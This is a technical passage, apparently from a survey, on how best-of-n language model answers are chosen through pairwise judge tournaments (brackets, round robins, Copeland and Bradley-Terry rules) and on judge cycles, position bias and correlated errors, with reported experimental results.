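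At n = 64, the bracket winner may beat only 6 others when another candidate beats 62. Hulett shows that no procedure with n − 1 matches can guarantee a better ratio if it must also return the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. To improve the ratio with more matches, Hulett proposes playing the first rounds as a bracket and then holding a round robin among the survivors, which still returns any Condorcet winner. At n = 64, three knockout rounds leave eight candidates after 56 matches. A round robin among those eight brings the total to 84, and its winner beats at least seven others. With only one knockout round, the total is 528 matches and the minimum rises to 17.

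### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

Majority voting, like breaking ties by likelihood, can turn consistent rankings into a cycle. Suppose each match goes to the candidate that at least two of three voters prefer. Likelihood ranks the candidates A, B, C, a reward model ranks them B, C, A, and a third judge ranks them C, A, B.

| Match | Likelihood | Reward model | Third judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
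| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found it in a benchmark of language models, where the voters are three measurements and the candidates are whole models. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5, then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output, followed by GPT-4, then Qwen1.5. By majority, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. They found cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of models and measurements, so 51 in 57 is not the chance that a given combination has a cycle.

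They also set out conditions that rule out cycles. The easiest to picture is single-peakedness, which holds if the candidates can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite position and likes candidates less the further they lie from it on either side. Answers arranged from short to long would satisfy this if every voter had an ideal length and cared about nothing else. With three candidates, the condition requires that no voter ranks the middle one last. In the table's example, likelihood ranks C last, reward ranks A last and the third judge ranks B last, so no candidate can take the middle place. On the benchmark, the condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measurements.

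The weighted sum of log-probability and reward can't produce a cycle, because each candidate has a single score.

### Rock, paper, scissors in a bracket

The base model's frequencies partly determine which member of a cycle wins. Suppose the base model writes three kinds of answer, rock, paper and scissors, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The judge always prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, and is equally likely to pick either of two answers of the same kind. The round-by-round formula for brackets then gives each kind's chance of winning. For n = 2, rock wins if both candidates are rock (25%) or if one is rock and the other is scissors (20%), so its chance is 45%.

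| n | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| 8 | 22% | 60% | 17% |
| 16 | 13% | 63% | 24% |
| 64 | 6% | 40% | 53% |
| 256 | 11% | 8% | 82% |

Paper overtakes rock because rocks are its most common opponents. Once paper dominates the later rounds, scissors has easy opponents and takes the lead. By n = 2,048, scissors has eliminated most papers, and rock leads again with 54%. The judge and the base model are the same in every row, so the result doesn't converge on any particular answer as n grows. If the three kinds were equally common, each would win a third of the time at every n.

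In a large pool, a typical paper beats 65% of the other candidates (all the rocks and half of the other papers), a typical rock beats 45%, and a typical pair of scissors beats 40%. A round robin therefore returns a paper however large the pool becomes, while the bracket at n = 256 usually returns scissors, which beat the fewest candidates.

The bracket still does reasonably well here at the pool sizes developers commonly use. On average, its winner would beat 56% of the base model's output at n = 8 but only 42% at n = 256, compared with 50% for a candidate picked at random.

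Hulett's main theorem shows how far this can go. It concerns the bracket winner's average Copeland score under random seeding, divided by the highest Copeland score in the pool. For the least favourable set of results, this ratio shrinks roughly as

2^(−c√(log₂ n))

where c is a positive constant that the proof confines to a range. The ratio falls towards zero, although slowly. Picking a candidate at random guarantees a ratio of at least one half without any matches, because the average score is (n − 1)/2 and no score exceeds n − 1.

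The proof uses a rock-paper-scissors pattern. A large group of mediocre candidates beats a small weak group, a small strong group beats the mediocre candidates, and the weak group beats the strong one. Random seeding can't prevent a weak candidate from winning, because the bracket eliminates the mediocre candidates that would have beaten it.

Hulett also proves that the decline can't be faster than this form allows. At most 2k candidates can have a Copeland score below k, so very weak candidates are rare and are usually eliminated early.

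The theorem covers the worst case in enormous pools. Hulett's proof of the decline applies once log₂ n reaches 4,096, which would require a pool far larger than anyone could generate, so it gives no figure for n = 8 or n = 64. The table above is better evidence that the mechanism can matter at pool sizes a computer can handle, but only if the judge's preferences between common kinds of answer form a cycle.

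### How often are language model judges cyclic?

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured this with AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions. For each instruction, a judge compared every pair of answers from three different models, in both orders. The table compares their results with those of Guan and Du, whose candidates came from a single model, as in ordinary best-of-n. The ranges cover different sets of models for Xu and colleagues and different judge prompts for Guan and Du.

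| Judge | Source | Triples with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guan and Du | 4.3% to 10.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Guan and Du | 2.5% to 6.8% |
| A coin toss for each pair | Arithmetic | 25% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than random choice. Its verdicts depended mostly on the order of the answers. For over 96% of the instructions, swapping the order changed its preference in at least one of the three pairs. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were most common when the three models were about equally good. Best-of-n candidates come from one model and often have similar quality, so the upper end of GPT-4-Turbo's range is probably the better guide.

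Order effects explain only some of the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles even on instructions where reversing the order changed none of its preferences. Asking in both orders, instead of picking an order at random, reduced its cycles by 17% to 44%. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt helped only slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both order sensitivity and cycles.

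When Xu and colleagues averaged each pair's results over all the instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Best-of-n can't average this way because it chooses among answers to a single prompt.

Guan and Du's figures are for individual judge prompts, not for the five-prompt vote that decides a match. The prompt about edge cases was the least consistent for both judges. Voting could remove some cycles by outvoting a prompt's occasional errors, or create new cycles, as the three rankings above do.

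*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96%, for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to some cyclic group, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table, which give the share of triples that form a cycle. A single odd result can place many answers in one cyclic group. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that the last beats the first, only 5 of the 35 triples (14%) are cyclic, but all seven answers belong to a cyclic group.

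Yu and colleagues also treat a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, and count a tie as a win for each side. The judge from the earlier example, which can only detect large differences in quality, prefers A to C but sees no difference between A and B or between B and C. We would expect these verdicts from a consistent judge with limited precision, yet the measure counts all three answers as cyclic.

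The share of cyclic triples doesn't determine how often a pool has a Condorcet winner. Eight candidates form 56 triples. If the top three beat each other in a cycle and the other five rank in order below them, the pool has only one cyclic triple but no Condorcet winner. A pool can also have 14 cyclic triples, or 25%, and still have a Condorcet winner if all the cycles are among the seven candidates that the winner beats.

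A chess experiment by Guan and Du gives a rough indication of how often a pool has no Condorcet winner. GPT-5.2 gave eight answers to each of 300 problems, which asked it to complete the notation of a chess move so that the move was legal. The candidate with the highest Copeland score was right in 75.67% of the problems and the bracket winner in 70%, a difference of 17 problems. Both procedures return the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so if both used the same verdicts, at least 17 pools (about 6%) had none. Coin tosses in undecided matches may account for part of the difference.

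### Choosing from a cycle

Several rules still pick an answer when the verdicts form a cycle, but they can pick different ones. Such a cycle occurs if, for example, the judge prefers A to B with probability 90%, B to C with 60%, and C to A with 55%.

| Rule | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Bracket with random seeding | A, B or C, each one third of the time |
| Highest Copeland score | A three-way tie |
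| Bradley-Terry fit | A |
| Most likely order | A |
| Randomised equilibrium | A 18%, B 9%, C 73% |

The Copeland score counts each match as a full win, however narrow, so the three candidates have one win each. It always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it can require many matches. Hulett cites a proof that finding a candidate with the highest score, called a Copeland winner, can take all but two of the n(n − 1)/2 matches when n is odd. A knockout that lets candidates enter in several places can be designed to always find a Copeland winner among up to seven candidates, but not among eight or more.

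Finding the leading candidate takes fewer matches if it rarely loses. Beretta, Nardini and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs*, prove that the required number of matches grows in proportion to ℓn, where ℓ is the number of matches the leader loses. Confirming that no other candidate has a better record requires finding at least ℓ losses for each of the others. For n = 64 and ℓ = 2, that means at least 126 matches, far fewer than the 2,016 in a full round robin. Their algorithm achieves this rate without knowing ℓ in advance, and they prove that random choices can't improve on it. In tests on finding the best answer to a question, with a trained model judging each pair, their methods were up to 13 times as fast as a full round robin.

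Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce a cycle, but fitting them always produces an order. After a complete round robin, that order follows the sum of each candidate's win probabilities. In the example, A has 0.90 + 0.45 = 1.35, C has 0.95 and B has 0.70, so the fit selects A. Simple addition gives the same winner. Fitting is more useful when the schedule is incomplete, because the scores then account for the strength of each candidate's opponents.

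Unlike the Copeland score, this total can rank a Condorcet winner below another answer. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, Z is the Condorcet winner, but its total is 1.15 and Y's is 1.35. Which choice is better depends on what the probabilities mean. If 90% reflects a much larger difference in quality than 55%, the total uses information that the Copeland score leaves out. If the judge is overconfident about some kinds of answer, the total magnifies its errors.

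Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin followed by a Bradley-Terry fit for ranking models. The method raised the rank correlation with human preferences to 96.4%, from 95.0% when every model was measured against one fixed opponent. Since the fit only orders models by their total wins, the gain presumably comes from the wider range of opponents. The test ranked whole models over many instructions, so it doesn't show that the method picks better answers to one prompt.

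Under rules based on totals or average ranks, adding a candidate that has no chance of winning can also change the order of the others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length, then added Llama-2, which came last overall. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, behind two models it had outranked. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. In best-of-n, a ninth sample could likewise change which of the first eight answers the program returns. A Condorcet winner keeps its place unless the new candidate beats it.

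Another approach is to find the most likely order of the whole pool, treating the matches as independent evidence. Any order must contradict at least one verdict in a cycle, and the most likely order is the one whose contradicted verdicts have the smallest total log-odds. In the example, that order is A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrow preference for C over A.

Finding this order is very hard in general for large pools, but for eight candidates an exact method needs only about 2,048 steps (n × 2ⁿ). *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a much faster exact method for the special case where two numbers per candidate determine all the log-odds. The paper tests this method on comparisons of seven models by language model judges. Where the results contained a cycle, the method's shortfall from the best achievable likelihood was 44% smaller than the shortfall from ranking by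 average position. Likelihood here measures how well an order fits the judges' verdicts, not whether the top answer is good.

The last row of the table is a rule that picks the answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no candidate would beat the pick more than half the time. Munos and colleagues use this Nash equilibrium in training, and the rule applies it to a fixed pool. In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two. Those margins are 20 percentage points for A, 10 for B and 80 for C, so the probabilities are 18%, 9% and 73%.

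The rule always returns a Condorcet winner when there is one. It also ignores how many copies of each kind the pool contains. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it would return each kind a third of the time if all three are present, whereas the results of the bracket and the round robin depend on the base model's frequencies. Ignoring those frequencies helps if they reflect habit and hurts if they carry information about which answers are right.

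The equilibrium protects against a rival who knows the rule and chooses the best reply. A user who receives one answer faces no such rival, so the protection has little value here, and the equilibrium can give a different answer from one run to the next. For a small pool, the Copeland score with ties broken by total win probability seems more sensible. It always selects a Condorcet winner if one exists, and it selects A in the example. The choice of rule may not matter much if, as with GPT-4-Turbo, cycles arise mainly among answers of similar quality.

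### Beating every rival and being right

A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. If no two answers have the same length, the Condorcet winner in every pool is simply the longest answer, and every bracket returns it.

Yu and colleagues found that a judge can become more consistent with little gain in accuracy. They removed comparisons that conflicted with an overall order, about 20% of the total, from the judge's training data. The share of answers in cyclic groups fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with human judgements rose by only 0.6%.

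In Guan and Du's chess experiment, 80% of the 300 problems had at least one right answer in the pool. The candidate with the most wins was right in 75.67% of the problems, so in 13 problems it was wrong even though the pool contained a right answer. In another 60 problems all eight candidates were wrong, and a round robin or a bracket still returned one of them.

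## How often do judging errors eliminate the best candidate?

A bracket never eliminates a candidate that wins all its matches, but a judge that makes mistakes can make the best candidate lose. Suppose that one of n candidates is the best, and that the judge prefers it to any other candidate with probability p, independently in each match. To win a bracket, it has to win log₂ n matches in a row, so it survives with probability

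p^(log₂ n)

The program can reduce the risk by collecting several verdicts per match and using the majority. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time.

| Candidates | Rounds | Best survives, one verdict per match | Best survives, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 51% | 84% |
| 64 | 6 | 26% | 70% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 11% | 55% |

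For eight candidates, taking five verdicts per match raises the number of calls from 7 to 35. An even number of verdicts is wasteful. If the program asks twice and tosses a coin when the verdicts differ, the best candidate wins a match with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, the same as with one verdict.

### The knockout theorem

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how often a bracket returns a wrong answer. They classify answers only as right or wrong and make two assumptions about the problem at hand:

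- The base model writes a right answer with probability at least p_gen, which is above zero.
- For every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer, the judge prefers the right one with probability at least p_comp, which is above one half.

With n candidates and K independent verdicts per match, the probability of returning a wrong answer is at most

(1 − p_gen)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ exp(−2K(p_comp − 1/2)²)

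where the brackets around log₂ n mean rounding up. The first term is the chance that all n candidates are wrong, in which case no selection rule can help.

The second term covers judging errors. Any right candidate's path through the bracket has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ matches. If two right candidates meet on this path, the winner is right either way. If a right candidate meets a wrong one, the K verdicts fail to produce a majority for the right candidate with probability at most exp(−2K(p_comp − 1/2)²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. The total risk is therefore at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ times the bound for one match.

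If the base model solves the circle problem 10% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time, 53 candidates with 40 verdicts per match guarantee a right answer at least 99% of the time. That takes 53 calls to generate the candidates and 2,080 to compare them. For eight candidates and five verdicts per match, the formula's upper bound on the failure probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, although a single right candidate would survive 84% of the time. The bound describes how fast the failure rate falls as computation grows, but it is too loose to predict the results of a small bracket.

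Chen and colleagues also prove that K can stay fixed, even at one verdict per match. The chance of returning a right answer still approaches 100% as n grows, though more slowly. This chance rises even though the best candidate's own chance of winning falls with n, as in the table above, because any right candidate can win and larger pools contain more of them. With the same 10% and 80% and one verdict per match, the chance of a right answer rises from the 76% found earlier for n = 64 to about 99% at n = 1,024.

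The condition on the judge must hold for every pair, so a single wrong answer that the judge usually prefers to right ones violates it. The theorem also applies to one problem at a time, so it doesn't guarantee 100% accuracy on a benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested it on problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They chose problems where some but not all candidates were right and the judge seemed to be right more than half the time. Accuracy on these problems rose from 55% to 80% as n grew, then levelled off. A judge that is right in most comparisons on a problem can still be wrong about particular pairs, which would explain why accuracy stopped short of 100%.

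### The league theorem

The league algorithm matches each of the n candidates against K random opponents from the pool, with one verdict per match, and doesn't eliminate any candidates. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the program returns the candidate with the highest average.

In place of the condition on every pair, Chen and colleagues assume that the base model sometimes writes a right answer that is also "strong". An answer is strong if its average win rate against the base model's output exceeds that of every wrong answer by at least Δ. If strong answers have a probability of at least p_cs, the league returns a wrong answer with probability at most

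(1 − p_cs)ⁿ + 2n exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2n exp(−(n − 1)Δ²/8)

The three terms are the risks that the pool contains no strong answer, that K matches give a poor estimate of a candidate's win rate within the pool, and that the pool is not representative of what the base model writes.

In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, Δ equals the judge's accuracy minus one half. An accuracy of 80% gives Δ = 0.3, and the formula requires about 1,200 candidates with 1,200 matches each to guarantee 99%. In practice, far fewer are enough. In a test with 16 candidates, accuracy stopped improving once each candidate had faced four or five opponents.

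The league can still select a right answer when the judge prefers a particular wrong answer to it, provided the right answer does better overall. It fails if a wrong answer has an unusually high average win rate. Chen and colleagues show with two small examples that neither theorem's assumption implies the other. In both, the base model writes the right answer, A, 20% of the time and the wrong answers, B and C, 20% and 60% of the time. The last column applies the round-by-round formula for brackets to their examples.

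| Judge's preferences | Average win rates of A, B and C | Large league returns | Bracket returns A at n = 8, 64 and 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C 60% of the time; B beats C 90% | 58%, 72%, 40% | B | 31%, 44%, 54% |
| B beats A 60% of the time; A beats C 90%; B and C are even | 72%, 52%, 42% | A | 50%, 63%, 58% |

In the first example, B gets a high average by beating the common answer C, so a large league settles on B. The bracket eventually favors A, because C disappears in the early rounds and A usually beats B, but A's chance of winning doesn't exceed one half until n is around 256. In the second example, the bracket's chance of picking A rises at first because A easily beats C, then falls as more of the late matches are between A and B.

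### Errors that repeat

The gain from a majority of five depends on the errors being independent from one verdict to the next. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) studies this case and notes that the majority is right with high probability if each comparison is repeated a number of times proportional to log n. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) studies the case where comparing the same pair again always gives the same result. If a judge's errors persist like this, the best of eight candidates survives 51% of the time at p = 0.8, however many verdicts the program requests.

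Braverman and Mossel (2008) analyse this setting for a full round robin in *Noisy sorting without resampling*. The candidates have a true order, and the judge gives one fixed verdict on each pair, which is right with a probability above one half. Errors on different pairs are independent. No method can recover the true order of a large pool, but Braverman and Mossel prove that the order contradicting the fewest verdicts is close to it.

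Suppose every verdict is right with probability 0.8 and all orders are equally likely beforehand. The best and second-best candidates each beat any other candidate with probability 0.8, so only the match between them helps show which is better. That verdict is wrong 20% of the time, so no procedure can find the best candidate more than 80% of the time. Missing the best candidate often does little harm when quality varies by degrees, because the program tends to return another good one. When answers are either right or wrong, however, the next candidate in the judge's order may be wrong.

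Real judges probably fall between the two cases. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on four fifths of pairs and only 20% of the time on the rest, where something about the wrong answer misleads it. It is right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote of five judgments is right only 81% of the time, because voting raises accuracy on the easy pairs and lowers it on the misleading ones. This judge violates the knockout theorem's condition that p_comp exceeds one half for every pair, so the second term of the bound doesn't apply, however large K is.

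Sun and Dance (2012), in *When Majority Voting Fails*, found the same problem with human judges. Online workers compared six answers to each of four tasks (translating a Chinese idiom and solving three puzzles), seeing two, three or four answers at a time. The workers tended to prefer the right answer in only 5 of the 12 experiments, one for each task and number of answers shown. For one puzzle, Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the two-way comparisons imply that a worker would choose the right answer over its main rival 29% of the time. With a majority vote of five workers, that would fall to 14%.

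For language models, the clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who varied K, the number of verdicts per match. With a single model as judge, accuracy barely changed beyond K = 2, which was enough to present the two solutions in both orders. They attribute this to the judge's low sampling temperature of 0.1, at which a model gives nearly the same reply whenever a prompt is repeated. A higher temperature would vary the replies more, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than not.

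Guan and Du compared their five aspect prompts with a general question about which solution is better, asked once or five times per match. The table shows the bracket's accuracy with eight solutions by GPT-5.2. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields.

| Problems | General question, once | General question, five times | Five aspect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
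| AIME | 66.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT | 28.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| HLE | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Chess moves | 59.3% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

Repeating the question added at most 3.2 points, and varying it added 4.0 to 13.3 points more than repeating it for the same number of calls. Guan and Du attribute the difference to correlated errors, since five replies to one question are likely to share a mistake. But the chess figures also fit another explanation. The general question may have done badly mainly because it was a weak judge, even if its errors were largely independent. A single GPT-5.2 answer was right 57.3% of the time, so the general question improved on a random choice by only 2.0 points when asked once and by 4.3 when asked five times. When a judge is barely better than chance, taking the majority of five independent verdicts multiplies its lead over chance by about 1.9, which would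 also give an improvement of roughly 4 points over a random choice.

Either way, the program gains more from verdicts by judges with different weaknesses. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two models and two problems. One model is right in 70% of comparisons on the first problem and no better than chance on the second, while the opposite is true of the other model. If each model makes half of the comparisons, accuracy is 60% on both problems, so repeating the comparisons now helps on both.

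### Formats with the same number of calls

A round robin gives the best candidate a chance to recover from a loss, but in a small pool this helps less than it seems. Suppose the best of four candidates wins each match with probability p, and the other three are evenly matched. In a bracket, the best candidate wins with probability p² because it has to win two matches.

In a round robin, it wins all three matches with probability p³ and then has the most wins. With probability 3p²(1 − p), it wins exactly two. The candidate that beat it may then finish ahead, or one or two others may tie with it. Going through the eight possible outcomes of the other three matches, and breaking ties at random, gives the best candidate a one-third chance of being returned. With fewer than two wins it can't finish first. The total is

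p³ + p²(1 − p) = p²

The two procedures are equally good, but the bracket takes three matches and the round robin takes six.

The round robin does better in larger pools. In a bracket, the best candidate needs an unbroken run of wins, and the run gets longer as n grows. In a round robin, its lead grows in proportion to n, while the luck in each total grows only with the square root of n. At n = 64 and p = 0.8, the best candidate wins about 50 of its 63 matches on average and each of the others wins about 31, with typical fluctuations of 3 or 4. The round robin therefore returns the best candidate about 99% of the time, while the bracket does so 26% of the time. (This exceeds the 80% limit above because the other candidates are now evenly matched. The second-best no longer has the same record as the best.)

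The comparison is fairer when the bracket can spend extra calls on repeated verdicts. The table assumes p = 0.8 and evenly matched rivals.

| Procedure | Calls | Best wins, independent errors | Best wins, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket of 4 | 3 | 64% | 64% |
| Bracket of 4, three verdicts in the final | 5 | 72% | 64% |
| Round robin of 4 | 6 | 64% | 64% |
| Bracket of 8 | 7 | 51% | 51% |
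| Bracket of 8, with 3, 5 and 5 verdicts per match in successive rounds | 27 | 80% | 51% |
| Round robin of 8 | 28 | 65% | 65% |

If errors are independent, a bracket with repeated verdicts is the better use of about 28 calls. If errors are persistent, the round robin is better, because a new opponent gives information that a repeated question doesn't. To choose between them, a developer can measure how often the judge repeats a mistake by asking it several times about pairs where the right answer is known.

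A program can also wait until a candidate has lost several times before removing it. Sun and Dance compared six translations of an idiom and removed each one after 16 losses. The right translation was the last one left, after 91 comparisons. *May the best man win* simulates sports tournaments. In its simulations, the seeded "draw and process" format was a strong option for a small number of games. In this format, everyone enters two knockouts with different pairings, and the two winners play off. With eight candidates, p = 0.8 and independent errors, it takes at most 15 matches and returns the best candidate 66% of the time. When the players were closely matched and more games were possible, a round robin played twice was the most effective format in the simulations.

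*On Most Effective Tournament Plans With Fewer Games than Competitors* (Maurer, 1975) studies tournaments in which game results are independent and the best player wins each game with a probability of at least one half. For certain classes of win probabilities, Maurer proves that no plan with n − 1 games for n players is more likely to pick the best player than a knockout. For two large classes, he also proves that the best knockout is balanced.

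A ladder, in which the winner of each match stays on to face the next candidate, shows why balance matters. Like the bracket, it takes seven matches for eight candidates, but a candidate in the first match has to win all seven. With p = 0.8 and the best candidate in a random position, the ladder returns it 42% of the time and the bracket 51%.

If n is not a power of 2, Maurer's plan uses just enough preliminary matches to reduce the field to a power of 2. With nine candidates, there is one preliminary match and then a bracket of eight, and the best candidate wins 49% of the time. If the program instead lets the last candidate in the list skip a round whenever an odd number remain, that candidate goes straight to the final and the other eight need four wins each. The best candidate's chance of winning, averaged over its position in the list, falls to 45%.

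A knockout is the best format with n − 1 matches, but Hulett points out that its chance of returning the strongest competitor generally shrinks towards zero as the field grows.

### What measured accuracy implies

When Guan and Du compared a right solution with a wrong one, the vote of their five prompts favoured the right one 78.4% to 92.3% of the time across four sets of problems and two generating models. For chess moves by GPT-5.2, the figure was 87.9%.

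At that accuracy, a lone right answer among eight wins all three rounds with probability 0.879³, or 68%, so the bracket eliminates it about one time in three. Guan and Du conclude that a bracket with such reliable verdicts is unlikely to eliminate the right solution, which holds when the pool contains several right answers. If half of the base model's answers are right, the bracket returns a right one about 95% of the time. If one in eight is right, it does so 50% of the time, and even a perfect judge could reach only 66%, because 34% of pools contain no right answer.

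Their count of failures shows the same dependence. The table covers brackets of 16 solutions by GPT-5.2. The third column is calculated from the second, and the last counts only problems with at least one correct solution among the 16.

| Problems | Right solution wins a mixed match | A lone right solution would survive | Bracket returned a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 85.6% | 54% | 128 of 130 |
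| HMMT | 82.9% | 47% | 39 of 40 |
| HLE | 78.4% | 38% | 46 of 84 |
| Chess moves | 87.9% | 60% | 217 of 243 |

The judge was less accurate on HMMT than on chess moves, yet the bracket missed an available right answer on only one HMMT problem, compared with 26 chess problems. This is probably because the solvable HMMT problems had several right solutions in the pool, so one wrong verdict rarely removed them all. On HLE, the bracket missed 38 of the 84 problems it could have solved. Developers have more reason to use additional verdicts or a round robin when right answers are rare.

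These calculations apply the same measured accuracy to every pair. If the errors are concentrated on a few misleading solutions, the bracket will do better than predicted on most problems and much worse on the problems where those solutions appear.

### Position bias

Guan and Du measured the effect of order on verdicts by counting how often the judge picked the solution shown first, which should happen half the time if order doesn't matter. When GPT-5-mini compared solutions by GPT-5.2, it picked the first in only 32% to 36% of comparisons. On HMMT problems, it picked the first 35% of the time for solutions by GPT-5.2 but 68% for solutions by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Since the same judge can favor either position on the same problems, a developer can't fix the bias by subtracting a constant.

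Comparing two solutions in both orders keeps either from benefiting from its position. Chen and colleagues put each solution first in half of the comparisons. Guan and Du toss a coin when the two orders give different answers. With a single prompt, this is no more accurate than comparing the solutions once in random order. If, for some pair, the judge always picks the solution shown second, both methods choose the right one half the time.

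The benefit of judging in both orders comes when several prompts vote. Suppose the judge picks the right solution with two of five prompts and whichever solution comes second with the other three. If all five prompts use the same order, the right solution wins 5–0 when it comes second and loses 2–3 when it comes first, so it wins half the time. If each prompt is run in both orders and a separate coin toss settles each disagreement, the right solution loses only if it loses all three tosses, so it wins 88% of the time. It would win every time if the three inconsistent prompts were ignored, so counting a disagreement between orders as an abstention seems better than tossing a coin.

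### Sensitivity to seeding

Seeding does not affect a lone best candidate's chance of winning if the judge is equally accurate whichever opponent that candidate faces, because it needs the same number of wins from any position. Seeding matters when the judge is more likely to wrongly prefer some opponents than others, or when correct candidates can eliminate each other early.

Guan and Du ran brackets of eight GPT-5.2 solutions with five random seedings for each problem. Across seedings, the number of correct results ranged from 206 to 214 out of 300 on chess moves, from 121 to 126 out of 150 on AIME and from 34 to 38 out of 93 on HMMT. They attribute this stability to most problems having several correct candidates, so if a bad draw eliminates one, others remain in the bracket.

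Results on individual problems can change while the total stays stable, because gains on some problems cancel losses on others. On chess moves, the number of correct answers varied by eight across five seedings. That is about the range we would expect if roughly 45 of the 300 problems each had a 50% chance of being answered correctly, depending on the seeding. So seeding has little effect on a benchmark score, but it could decide the answer to a noticeable share of individual prompts.

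## Which selection procedures do better in experiments?

In published tests, a bracket with a good judge has usually chosen better answers than a reward model, and a round robin has usually done at least as well as the bracket. Most comparisons of a bracket with a reward model use a different and often stronger judge in the bracket, so they don't isolate the effect of the format.

### Reward models against trained pairwise judges

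Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to compare solutions to mathematics problems. Given two solutions, it generates a written check of both and labels each one correct or incorrect. It was trained on 432,000 such judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in every one both labels were accurate.

Unlike an ordinary bracket, their knockout never pairs solutions with the same final answer. If the judge accepts only one solution in a pair, that one advances. If it accepts both, one advances at random, and if it rejects both, both are eliminated. A correct solution that the judge always accepts can therefore still lose at random to a wrong solution that the judge also accepts.

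The method was tested on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and the harder OlympiadBench, using solutions generated by Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows accuracy averaged over these three models and over n = 16, 32 and 64.

| Selection rule | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 58.3% | 24.6% |
| Pairwise model that gives scores without reasoning | 62.4% | 27.8% |
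| Best of seven pointwise reward models | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote on the final answer | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| Knockout with the trained judge | 73.0% | 33.9% |

The knockout beat the best reward model by 6.7 and 3.9 points. A majority vote, which needs no judge, also beat every reward model on average, and the knockout led it by only 3.6 and 1.1 points. The majority vote was ahead in two of the nine OlympiadBench settings, although Liu and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than all the baselines.

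The gain came mainly from problems of above-average difficulty. Every method was nearly perfect on the quarter of MATH-500 problems with the smallest share of wrong candidates. On the second-hardest quarter, with solutions by Llama-3.1-70B, the knockout was right on 89% of problems and the two plotted reward models were right on 62%. On the hardest quarter, the knockout was right on 22% and the better reward model on 14%.

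Written reasoning probably matters a good deal to the improvement. Reading two solutions together doesn't fully explain it, because the pairwise model without reasoning did worse than all seven pointwise models on MATH-500. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) directly compares two pairwise judges with the same starting model and training data, only one of which reasoned before answering. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the 7-billion-parameter judge was right 90.0% of the time with reasoning and 79.5% without it.

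With 32 candidates per question, a knockout tournament judged by the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 77.4% across three benchmarks. A conventional reward model of similar size, which outputs a score immediately, averaged 55.8%. The reasoning model compared candidates in pairs, wrote out its reasoning and was trained on different data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

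Liu and colleagues also ran a more closely controlled comparison. They trained a new version of their pairwise judge and a critic that reasons in writing but checks one solution at a time, using the same problems and computing budget for both. The pairwise judge told right solutions from wrong ones more accurately, with 70.4% accuracy against the critic's 67.7% on MATH problems and 64.2% against 56.9% on OlympiadBench.

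The advantage in selection was smaller. With 64 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B to each MATH-500 problem, the knockout selected a correct solution for 79.2% of the problems. A majority vote among the solutions that the critic had not rejected was correct on 78.6%, or three fewer problems.

Choosing the solution that the critic rated most likely to be correct gave 78.6% accuracy at n = 16 but only 76.4% at n = 64. The critic often gave extreme probabilities, such as 0.0006 and 0.9999 for two correct solutions that differed only slightly in wording. The lower accuracy at n = 64 is therefore probably another case of the winner's curse.

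### Aspect prompts with and without a bracket

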